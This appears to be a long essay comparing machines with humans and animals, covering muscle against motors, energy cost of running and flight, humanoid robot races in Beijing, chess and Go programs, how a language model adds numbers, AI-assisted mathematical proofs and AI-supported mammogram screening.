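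The 40% efficiency for muscle looks rather high. Burden and colleagues write that muscle fibres in most animals are closer to 30% efficient, and under 63% in the most extreme case measured. *Cross-bridge mechanics estimated from skeletal muscles' work-loop responses to impacts* cites 21% for a fast mouse muscle and 45% for a slow tortoise muscle. Those two figures cover only the step from ATP to movement. Cells lose about 30% of the energy in fat when they turn it into ATP, so even the tortoise muscle's 45% becomes about 32% overall.

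Muscles also use energy to switch on and off. Calcium starts a contraction, and the muscle has to pump it away before it can relax. *Metabolic Cost of Activation and Mechanical Efficiency of Mouse Soleus Muscle* found that switching on and off took 37% of the energy the muscle used when it shortened as it contracted. Whichever efficiency figure we use for muscle, a good motor at its best is at least 1.5 times as efficient, and usually two or three times.

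### The energy it takes to get somewhere

An efficient actuator does not guarantee an efficient runner. To compare how much energy runners of different sizes need, engineers and biologists use the cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance. In terms of power, this is

cost of transport = *P* / (*m* × *g* × *v*),

where *P* is the power used, *m* the mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and *v* the speed. The units cancel, and a lower number is better. Riener and colleagues estimate that an adult uses between 700 and 1,500 watts when running, depending on speed. A 70-kilogram runner who uses 900 watts at 3 metres a second has a cost of transport of

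900 / (70 × 9.81 × 3) ≈ 0.44.

That is close to the cost of transport of 0.47 that Riener and colleagues list for jogging. They list 0.38 for fast walking. All the robots they list had higher values. The four-legged MIT Cheetah came closest, at 0.52, while Cassie's value was 0.7 and that of Honda's humanoid ASIMO was 2. Although their motors can be more than twice as efficient as muscle, the robots used more energy than a person to carry each kilogram the same distance.

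Part of the explanation is that efficiency measures how much of the energy used becomes mechanical work, and much of what a leg does isn't work in this sense. A motor holding a knee bent does no mechanical work, so its efficiency is zero, but the current keeps heating its coils. *Traversing Steep and Granular Martian Analog Slopes With a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robot* (2021) reports that a walking robot spent about 55–70% of its energy holding itself up. Muscles also use energy to hold a position, but our bodies have other ways to save it. The Achilles tendon, for example, stretches as the foot takes our weight and springs back as we push off.

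Ranger, a walking robot built at Cornell University, shows that walking with motors need not take more energy than walking with muscles. According to *Zippy* (2025), its cost of transport was only 0.19, lower than a person's. Much of the saving came from letting the legs swing largely by themselves, like pendulums. Burden and colleagues report that Ranger once walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours on a single charge. The track was smooth, though, and a small rock could have tripped the robot. Ranger was not among Riener and colleagues' 27 robots, so its record doesn't contradict their results.

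### Good parts and poor runners

Riener and colleagues found that artificial sensors, joints and actuators generally matched or beat ours, but whole robots were worse at walking far, handling soft objects and switching between tasks. Robots that drew their power through a cable were also far behind people, so the weight of batteries can't be the whole explanation. One reason is that the robots had fewer ways to move. A fairly simple model of the human skeleton has 155 independent movements, while Atlas, one of the most agile robots of the time, had 28.

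Burden and colleagues asked the question about running in particular. They divided animals and robots into five subsystems and compared each:

- Power: a lithium battery delivers about nine times as much power per kilogram as an animal's metabolism, but stores far less energy.
- Frame: for its density, carbon fibre is about seven times as stiff as bone and six times as strong.
- Actuation: motors can exceed muscle's power per kilogram by a factor of ten or more, and with suitable gears and springs they match its torque.
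- Sensing: the best artificial light sensors can detect a single photon, as animals' eyes can, and strain gauges are far more sensitive than living sensors. But we have about 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors, whereas robots usually have a handful of sensors.
- Control: signals take at least a thousand times longer to travel through nerves than through a network cable, even after allowing for the size of the runner. Brains, however, have vastly more neurons and connections than the artificial networks that Burden and colleagues compared them with.

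The engineered parts equalled or beat the biological ones on most measures, but Burden and colleagues still judged animals better at covering distance, turning, jumping, and coping with damage or rough ground. They concluded that animals' parts work together better. In support, they imagined a cyborg with the best of everything, including muscles, carbon-fibre bones, fast cables and an enormous brain. They suspected it would still run worse than an animal, even in a simulation where nothing breaks and the controller knows the exact position of every limb, because nobody knows how to combine such parts well.

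This argument by elimination is weaker than a direct test. Burden and colleagues did not run the simulation, and "integration" could be a name for whatever their measurements missed. Burden comes close to saying so in a later commentary, *Why can animals outrun robots?*, which suggests that researchers may be measuring the wrong things when they assess the parts. Integration does have a concrete meaning for muscle, though. Kaushik Jayaram, who co-wrote the review, points out in CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* that the muscles at the front of the thigh move the leg, break down fats and sugars for power, and contain nerves that sense pain and pressure. A robot usually needs a separate motor, battery and sensors, plus wiring and brackets to connect them.

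BP2 provides more direct evidence. Tao and colleagues based it on Christiaan Huygens's 1665 observation that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fell into step. Each pendulum moved the beam slightly, and the beam moved the other pendulum. A robot's legs are similarly connected through its trunk. In a simulation of running at 10 metres a second, reversing a thigh's backward swing takes about 250 newton-metres of torque, 2.5 times what the motor can produce. If the timing is right, the movement of the rest of the body makes up the difference. Tao and colleagues found that some extra weight in the right places can help, although designers had usually made robots' legs as light as possible.

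BP2 reached 10.74 metres a second outdoors. Its hind legs peaked at 1,620 and 1,765 watts, about the same as the 1,706 watts reported for HOUND, an earlier electric robot with a top speed of 6.5 metres a second. The two robots differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but greater motor power can hardly explain such a large difference in speed.

Energy storage is an exception, because here a single part explains much of an animal's advantage. Fat delivers about 6.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and a robot's battery about 0.2. In Burden and colleagues' supplement, a 100-kilogram person carries 18 kilograms of fat, which could deliver 120 kilowatt-hours. A battery storing as much would weigh 600 kilograms. Muscles waste more energy than motors, but at assumed efficiencies of 30% for muscle and 90% for motors, fat still provides about 11 times as much mechanical energy per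 kilogram as a battery. An animal can therefore travel much further than a robot without refuelling. Burden adds that this advantage disappears if the robot can recharge at power sockets along the way.

Muscle can also repair itself after an injury and grow stronger with repeated use, whereas a motor with a burnt-out coil stays broken until someone replaces it. A ten-second test doesn't measure self-repair, but it matters a great deal to an animal that has to keep running for years without maintenance. It matters much less in a workshop with spare parts, where a technician can replace a motor faster than a torn muscle heals.

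No single part determines how well a machine runs, so comparing motors with muscles would have misled people about whether robots could outrun us. In 2024, motors had more power per kilogram than muscles, but robots were still slower than humans. This didn't mean that fast running requires muscle. By August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026), humanoid robots had beaten the human records for 100 metres and the half-marathon.

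## Engines, aircraft and running robots

Robots have only recently begun to outrun us, but machines have been more powerful than people for centuries. Watermills were an early example, but they needed a river, whereas steam engines could work wherever people could bring fuel and water.

### Horsepower

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen installed a steam engine at a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands, to pump out water. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, and a jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum. The air outside pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam turned this into an upward pull on the pump. The engine made about 12 strokes a minute, and each stroke raised about 45 kilograms of water by 47 metres. Its useful power was therefore about

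45 × 9.81 × 47 × 12/60 ≈ 4,150 watts.

A labourer can keep up about 75 watts through an eight-hour day, so Newcomen's engine did the work of about 55 labourers, or of 165 working in shifts if it ran day and night. But a top cyclist can produce about 400 watts for an hour and well over 1,000 for a few seconds, so an engine's advantage over people depends on how long the job lasts.

James Watt patented an improvement in 1769. His engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot and the engine burned much less coal. Watt later wanted to sell engines to mill owners who used horses, and they needed to know how many horses an engine would replace. He reckoned that a mill horse pulled with a force of 180 pounds while walking round a circle with a radius of 12 feet, and that it completed 2.4 laps a minute. Each lap was about 75.4 feet, so the horse's power was

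180 × 75.4 × 2.4 ≈ 32,600 foot-pounds a minute.

Watt rounded this up to 33,000 foot-pounds per minute, which is 746 watts, or about the output of ten labourers. Few horses can work that hard all day, so a mill owner who replaced ten horses with a ten-horsepower engine probably gained some power.

The early engines could sustain more power than a person, but they wasted most of their energy. Newcomen's turned less than 1% of the energy in its coal into useful work, and Watt's first engines perhaps 3%, while a person pedalling a bicycle manages 20% or more. The engines also weighed many tonnes and were fixed in place. The waste mattered little at coal mines, where fuel was cheap, but it mattered a lot at the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, which had to bring in their coal by sea. The price of coal therefore largely determined whether an engine was worth having.

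### Flying without flapping

Many early designers of flying machines copied birds. In the late fifteenth century Leonardo da Vinci drew machines whose pilots would flap the wings with their arms and legs. The physiologist Giovanni Borelli argued in 1680 that nobody could fly this way, because a bird's flight muscles make up a much larger share of its weight than the corresponding muscles do of ours. Borelli was nearly right about flapping. In 2010 a University of Toronto team finally built a flapping aircraft, Snowbird, that a pilot could keep in the air by pedalling, but it flew for only about 20 seconds after a car towed it off the ground.

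A bird's wings both hold the bird up and push it forward. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft that separated the two jobs. If a fixed wing meets the air at a slight upward angle, it pushes air down as it moves forward, and the air pushes the wing up. Separating the jobs makes the designer's task much easier, because the wing can be rigid and the engine only has to turn a propeller. The aircraft that the Wright brothers flew in 1903 had a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower, about as much power as 120 labourers could sustain. Its longest flight on the first day lasted 59 seconds and covered 260 metres.

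Separating the two jobs also let people fly a useful distance under their own power. In 1979 Bryan Allen pedalled the Gossamer Albatross, an extremely light aircraft with long fixed wings and a propeller, across the English Channel. It needed about 300 watts in still air, which a fit cyclist can keep up for some time. Borelli was right that our muscles are weak for our weight, but whether they are strong enough for flight also depends on how much power the machine needs.

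Aircraft now far exceed birds in speed and load. A Boeing 747-400 can take off weighing about 400 tonnes and cruise at about 900 kilometres an hour. The heaviest flying birds weigh around 20 kilograms, and even the fastest birds stay well below 200 kilometres an hour in level flight, though a diving peregrine falcon can exceed 300.

### Energy used in flight

The 747's advantage is much less clear if we ask how much energy flying takes. AI Impacts (2020) compared flying animals and machines on two measures. The first multiplies a flyer's mass by the distance it covers and divides by the energy it uses. This gives a large flyer credit for moving a large weight, and we can convert the result into a cost of transport, for which lower is better. These are the average estimates for five of the flyers:

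| Flyer | Kilogram-metres per joule | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 2.4 |

The 747 is about 15 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer, but an albatross needs less than a third as much energy as the 747 to carry each kilogram the same distance. The 747 is more efficient than a butterfly, and both the 747 and the albatross are more efficient than a human jogger, whose cost of transport (energy used divided by weight times distance) is over 0.4.

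The second measure ignores mass and counts only distance per unit of energy. A monarch butterfly can fly between 100 and 600 kilometres on one kilojoule, while a 747 moves about two millimetres. *flights of wonder*, a post about the comparison, estimates that a monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry. But this measure mostly favours small fliers, and a monarch weighs only about half a gram, so the first measure is more useful to anyone who wants to move a load.

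The winner on the first measure depends on what counts as energy use. The original 2020 version of AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* put the albatross ahead of the best machine by a factor of two to eight. It also suggested that more determined efforts would not easily produce something much better, since all the flyers fell within a factor of 100 of one another. In 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft that scored 111.7 kilogram-metres per joule, about 50 times the albatross's average. The updated page concludes that engineers beat evolution on this measure.

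The Zephyr's score leaves out the energy it collects from sunlight in flight, and the albatross's score leaves out the energy it gets from the wind, which it uses to travel long distances with little flapping. The comparison therefore shows that an aircraft can go a very long way on very little stored energy if the sun keeps supplying more. It does not show that the aircraft's motors and wings use energy 50 times as efficiently as a bird does. Among the flyers in the table, which get no power from the sun, the albatross is clearly ahead.

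AI Impacts calls this weak evidence, because it covers only a few flyers and neither engineers nor evolution designed any of them purely to do well on these measures. An albatross, for example, also has to catch fish and raise chicks. Engineers still hope to learn from animals. *Bio-Inspired Drag Reduction, Power Management, and Energy Harvesting* (2025) reviews features that aircraft designers might borrow, such as riblets, tiny structures on bird feathers that reduce drag.

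### The Beijing half-marathon

Cars outran sprinters more than a century ago, but on wheels. Humanoid robots are a closer test of whether running well requires muscle, because they run on two legs powered by motors.

In April 2025 Beijing held the first half-marathon for humanoid robots, alongside a race for people. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that 21 robots started and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) describes it as about 1.8 metres tall and 55 kilograms, much like a slim adult. It averaged 2.2 metres a second, slower than many amateur runners, and needed three battery changes and a human pacer to follow.

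A year later, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor won the same race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, running without remote control. That was nearly seven minutes faster than the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds, which the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set a month earlier.

Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026) describes how Honor's engineers stopped the robot overheating. They adapted a sealed cooling system from the company's smartphones to pump up to six litres of water a minute past the hottest parts, especially the motors in the joints. The robot also had simple blades instead of the five-fingered hands of another Honor robot, which made it more aerodynamic but presumably unable to pick things up. Honor could also change its robot's leg length between races, which no human athlete can do. The legs were 95 centimetres long,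 and Honor lengthened them to 1.05 metres before its next big competition, in August, as Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*.

Bell (2026), in *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing*, reports that people remotely controlled about 60% of the other robots. One of these, also from Honor, finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The organisers added 20% to the times of remote-controlled robots, which raised its time to just under 58 minutes, so the autonomous robot won. Another robot collapsed at the start line, and one ran into a barrier.

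How much remote control matters depends on which capacity we are comparing. A remote-controlled robot can still show that motors drive a pair of legs faster than muscles do, because the operator supplies none of the power, but it can't show that a machine can run the race by itself. In Huanqiu's *人形机器人,更快更高更强* (2025), Tiangong's developers say that a remote-controlled robot temporarily borrows a human brain, which perceives the surroundings, plans the route and helps with balance. The 2026 winner had to do all of this itself.

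### The 2026 robot games

In August 2026 Beijing held the second World Humanoid Robot Games, with 2,056 robots and 51 events in an indoor speed-skating arena. The fastest robots beat the human record in three track events:

| Event | Robot winner, 2025 | Robot winner, 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s (adjusted) | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
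| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s |

The robot that won the 100 metres, a new version of Tiangong Ultra, averaged 11.6 metres a second, while Usain Bolt averaged 10.4 when he set the human record in 2009. The robot that won the 1,500 metres averaged 10.6 metres a second, slightly faster than Bolt's average over 100 metres. The fastest human over 1,500 metres averaged 7.3.

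The robots' lead was also much larger in the longer race. The winner took 31% less time than the human record over 1,500 metres, but only 10% less over 100 metres. Human runners can't sprint for long because muscles use up their fastest sources of energy within seconds and then depend on how quickly the heart and lungs supply oxygen. A robot's battery doesn't need oxygen, so the robot can hold nearly the same speed until the battery runs low or a part overheats.

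All four robots in the 400-metre final beat the human record, the slowest in 40.08 seconds, and six robots beat it in the 1,500 metres, so these were not freak results. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* reports that the three robots behind Tiangong Ultra in the 400 metres were Honor robots, so two companies had built robots that could beat the record at that distance. According to Beijing News' *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026), the rules required every robot in the running events to be fully autonomous and have rubber soles, and banned the spikes that human sprinters wear.

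Only the large robots outran the best people. The games had a separate class for small robots, and Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) gives the winning times in that class as 11.98 seconds for 100 metres and 45.66 seconds for 400 metres. Both times are slower than the human records. A good club sprinter could match the first, and an international-class runner could match the second.

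Two years earlier, Burden and colleagues had concluded that nobody knew how to combine good motors, frames and sensors into a robot that ran as well as an animal. The new robots still can't match animals on rough ground, but they run fast on two legs without muscle, so Premise 3 ("only by M") is false for this activity, even in its weaker form.

### How fast the robots were in 2025

Sources disagree about how much the sprinters had improved. Most give the winning 100-metre time in 2025 as 21.50 seconds, but Global Times (2026) gives the best time that year as over 12 seconds.

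The 21.50 seconds is itself not what the clock showed. Yu (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*, explains that the organisers multiplied the times of autonomous robots by 0.8 and left the times of remote-controlled robots unchanged. Two remote-controlled H1 robots, from the Chinese company Unitree, finished the final in 22.08 and 24.53 seconds. Tiangong Ultra, which was autonomous, won with 21.50. Yu doesn't make clear whether this was before or after the adjustment, but Huanqiu reports that an H1 crossed the line first. Tiangong Ultra must therefore have taken more than 22.08 seconds, and its actual time was

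21.50 / 0.8 ≈ 26.9 seconds.

The figure of 12 seconds is almost certainly a mistake. The H1 robots had taken nearly 20 seconds in the semi-finals, and nothing else suggests that any robot came close to 12. The writer may have confused the time with the improvement, since the first record of the 2026 games, 9.39 seconds, was 12.11 seconds less than 21.50. By clock time, the best autonomous robot became about three times as fast in one year.

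### Jumps and relays

The high jump is harder to compare. At the opening ceremony, a Tiangong robot jumped 2.88 metres, and many reports compared this with the human record of 2.45 metres, which Javier Sotomayor of Cuba has held since 1993. But Sotomayor took a run-up and went over a bar backwards, while the robot jumped from a standing start. Global Times' *China's humanoid robots break records at WHRG* (2026) explains that officials attach a tag to the lowest point of a robot's body and measure how high it rises.

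This may well be a harder test than Sotomayor's, because the robot has no run-up and even its lowest point has to reach the measured height. But the robot has no bar to clear, so it doesn't need to bend its body around one, which is much of a high jumper's skill. The standing high jump, an Olympic event until 1912, is a closer comparison, though it also involves a bar. The best human mark in it is about 1.90 metres. The Tiangong team later won the robots' event with a jump of 3.4 metres, so robots are probably better than people at jumping straight up, however we measure it.

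People are still ahead of robots in the long jump. The best robot in 2025 jumped 1.25 metres, and Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) reports that some robots jumped more than 7 metres a year later. The human record, set with a run-up, is 8.95 metres.

Robots did far worse in the 4 × 100 metre relay. Only the Tiangong team completed the race, in 4 minutes and 11.44 seconds, while the human record is 36.84 seconds. On the same day, a Tiangong robot ran 100 metres alone in 8.86 seconds. If each robot in the relay had needed 10 seconds to run its 100 metres, the team would have spent about three and a half minutes on everything else. A team member told Global Times that the hardest part was passing the baton, because the track was only 2.1 metres wide and two large robots could easily collide.

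### After the finish line

Many of the robot sprinters could not stop after the finish line. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes several, including the champion, crashing into a padded barrier. Some robots gave off sparks, staff ran over with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers.

The arena was partly to blame. SBS's *Faster than Usain Bolt* reports that the barrier stood only several metres past the line. A robot that brakes with a force equal to its own weight needs *v*²/2*g* to stop, which from 11.6 metres a second is

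11.6² / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 7 metres.

Human sprinters take much longer than that to slow down, so Bolt would probably have hit the barrier too.

The crashes don't change the times, since a race ends at the finish line, but they do affect how many races a runner can finish without repairs. Beijing News reports that the organisers turned an underground car park into a repair shop, where 24 workstations were busy from seven in the morning until eleven at night. A human sprinter can run a heat, a semi-final and a final with little more than food and rest in between.

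The running impressed roboticists, but they doubted that it would carry over to other work. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls the sprint a significant milestone because balance, impacts and control all become harder as a robot speeds up. But he thinks it matters more whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. Popa reports that roboticists consider speed on a known course far easier for a machine than folding laundry. Tiangong Ultra's makers say in Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint* that they designed the model specifically for track and field.

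Cold weather and a longer course can also stop a robot. Men's Fitness' *A robot tried an Antarctic ultra. It lasted 3 km* (2026) reports on Qestr, an 80-centimetre humanoid that entered a 100-mile race in Antarctica in November 2026. Qestr wore a thermal jacket, but its battery failed after about three kilometres at about −24°C. Qestr was much smaller than the record-breaking robots, so its failure doesn't show how far they would have got. A larger robot could carry a larger battery, and a support crew could warm or replace the battery along the way. Human runners carry far more energy as fat, and burning it keeps them warm. The winner, Yusheng Ni, ran the 100 miles in just over 17 hours.

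## Machines against human experts at mental tasks

A chess game has as clear a result as a 100-metre race, and IBM notes that people long considered chess an ideal test for computers. Machines have also competed with experts at Go, mathematics, reading medical images and persuasion. All of these machines worked differently from the experts, though some differed much more than others.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

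In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second.

To choose a move, Deep Blue went through the moves open to it, the possible replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the positions at the end of these lines using features its programmers had chosen, such as which side had more pieces and how safe the kings were. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. Suppose that move A allows two replies, which lead to scores of +1 and 0 for the computer. The opponent would choose the reply that leads to 0, so A is worth 0. If the computer then finds a reply to move B that leads to −5, it can reject B without checking the other replies, because B is worth at most −5.

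Human players examine far fewer positions. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong players to think aloud while they chose a move, and found that even grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 continuations. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players. The 12 masters among them took about 11 minutes and mentioned 58 positions on average. Deep Blue could have examined some 136 billion in that time. Players no doubt consider positions they don't mention, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

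Players two classes below the masters mentioned almost as many positions (57) but chose worse moves, so the masters' advantage didn't come mainly from searching more. The weaker players considered 6.5 different first moves on average and the masters only 3.2, so the masters seemed to know which moves were worth examining.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) suggested how chess masters find good moves with little search. They showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembers each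 group as a single item. The study had only three players, but its results agreed with de Groot's. By the usual estimate, a master has learned some 50,000 chunks, and recognising them brings good moves to mind.

Deep Blue also relied on human knowledge of chess. Grandmasters helped its programmers, who gave it prepared opening moves. But it chose most of its moves by searching on a scale that no person could attempt. World-class chess therefore does not require a master's way of seeing the board, though studies of masters might suggest that it does.

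The match was close, and if Deep Blue had drawn one of the games it won, the match would have been tied. Chess programs have since improved so much that even the best players have no realistic chance against them.

### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

Deep Blue's method would not have worked for Go. According to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 250 in Go. Looking six moves ahead, three for each side, can therefore mean examining

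35⁶ ≈ 1.8 billion lines in chess, or

250⁶ ≈ 240 trillion lines in Go.

At 200 million positions a second, the first would take nine seconds and the second two weeks. Go positions are also harder to score by rule. All the stones are alike, so counting them is a poor guide to who is winning.

Silver and colleagues used two neural networks to reduce how many moves AlphaGo considered and how far ahead it looked. The policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, learned to predict strong human players' moves from 30 million positions, and eventually predicted 57% of them correctly. A copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network, which estimates who will win, learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself. AlphaGo Zero later used a single network for both tasks.

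To decide which move to explore next, the search adds two numbers for each move. One is the average result so far of the lines that begin with that move. The other is a bonus proportional to

*P* / (1 + *N*),

where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.4 and another 0.0001, and nothing else separates them. The search tries the likely move first and keeps returning to it. But after 3,999 tries its bonus has shrunk to 0.4/4,000 = 0.0001, and the unlikely move gets its turn. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

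In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game, a stone placed further from the edge than professionals would normally play at that stage. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned from human games that people would almost never choose such a move, but its search favoured it anyway. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but after seeing it play he concluded that "surely, AlphaGo is creative", according to Google DeepMind. Lee won the fourth game with a move that Google rated just as unlikely.

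AlphaGo's method was closer to a human player's than Deep Blue's was. Google Research's *AlphaGo* points out that Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did. AlphaGo's policy network picks out a few good moves at a glance, much as a chess master does. An improved copy of this network, using no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. The original network, which imitated human players, worked better in the search than the stronger copy, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

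AlphaGo's victory made it hard to maintain that machines win only where brute calculation is enough, as a critic could have said after Deep Blue won in 1997. But AlphaGo worked more like a person than Deep Blue did, so its victory is weaker evidence that a mechanism very different from a person's can win.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model learns to predict text, some of which contains sums, but nobody programs it to add. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59.

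The model runs two processes side by side. One estimates the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other works out only the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and the model has memorised the sums of single digits, as schoolchildren do, so it finds that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the model answers 95. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than five.

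At school, we learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described this method. They traced the sum again in that conversation and found the same two processes. The model learns to explain addition from people's written explanations, separately from learning to add.

The model may really be able to add even if it describes its method wrongly, since human experts don't always describe their own methods reliably either. Chase and Simon thought that chess masters perceived the board too quickly to describe the process accurately, so they timed the masters' glances and pauses instead.

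The researchers also tested whether the last-digit process affects the model's answers. The process was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the part that responds to 6 and 9 with the part for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model evidently uses the same procedure even where the text doesn't look like a sum. This supports saying that the model can add if a general procedure is enough, as Millière and Rathkopf hold.

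This doesn't make the model better at sums than people. A careful ten-year-old also gets 95, and a pocket calculator is more reliable than either.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school pupils, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. They beat most of the contestants, but five teenagers got full marks. The models had the same time limits as the pupils and no human help during the contest. Google's model could follow several lines of reasoning at once, which a contestant cannot easily do.

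Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test run by Epoch AI, consists of research-level math problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026. Mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so each was within reach of at least one specialist. But few mathematicians, if any, could solve problems from so many fields.

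In late 2025 people and machines were still sharing the work on some open problems, according to 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！* (2025). Wouter van Doorn had an idea for disproving part of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Terence Tao gave the step it depended on to a Google model, which proved it in ten minutes. Tao then simplified the proof, and Boris Alexeev used another AI system, Aristotle, to put the argument into Lean, a language for checking proofs. A few days later Aristotle's makers announced that it had solved another Erdős problem by itself. That problem had been open for nearly 30 years, though the mathematician Thomas Bloom pointed out that the solution was short and relatively easy.

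The problems soon became much harder. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 and released 706 significant results at once in October. In early November a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The conjecture says that quantum computers answering yes-or-no questions cannot, on most random inputs, get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

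The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. There are about 455 million primes up to ten billion, and the formula's estimate is only about 3,100 too high. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and specialists confirmed the next day that it is correct.

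Alpöge chose the direction. In the announcement, which appears in thezvi's post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a much simpler problem and finding the right place to try them in the full problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. One of its suggestions was to repeat an operation called a theta lift √X times in an argument about numbers up to X, or a thousand times for numbers up to a million. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Alpöge admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof.

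The proof also looks unlike human work. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read it. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it. But the ideas in such proofs can be familiar. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

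People might have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo released an unfinished draft of about 900 pages. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Masullo had worked on it for nearly 12 years without AI. The article also quotes Steven Strogatz, who credits Alpöge's guidance for the result. The finished proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and a machine can do together. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is better evidence of what a machine can do with little guidance, though the problem is less famous.

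### Reading mammograms

No procedure settles whether a faint shadow on a breast X-ray is cancer, and experts miss some cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the system marking suspicious areas. The system's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, according to *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026).

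Screening with AI found 338 of 420 cancers, or 80.5%, while screening without it found 262 of 355, or 73.8%. Doctors diagnosed the rest later, before the next screening or within two years. The false alarm rate was about 1.5% in both groups, and AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.
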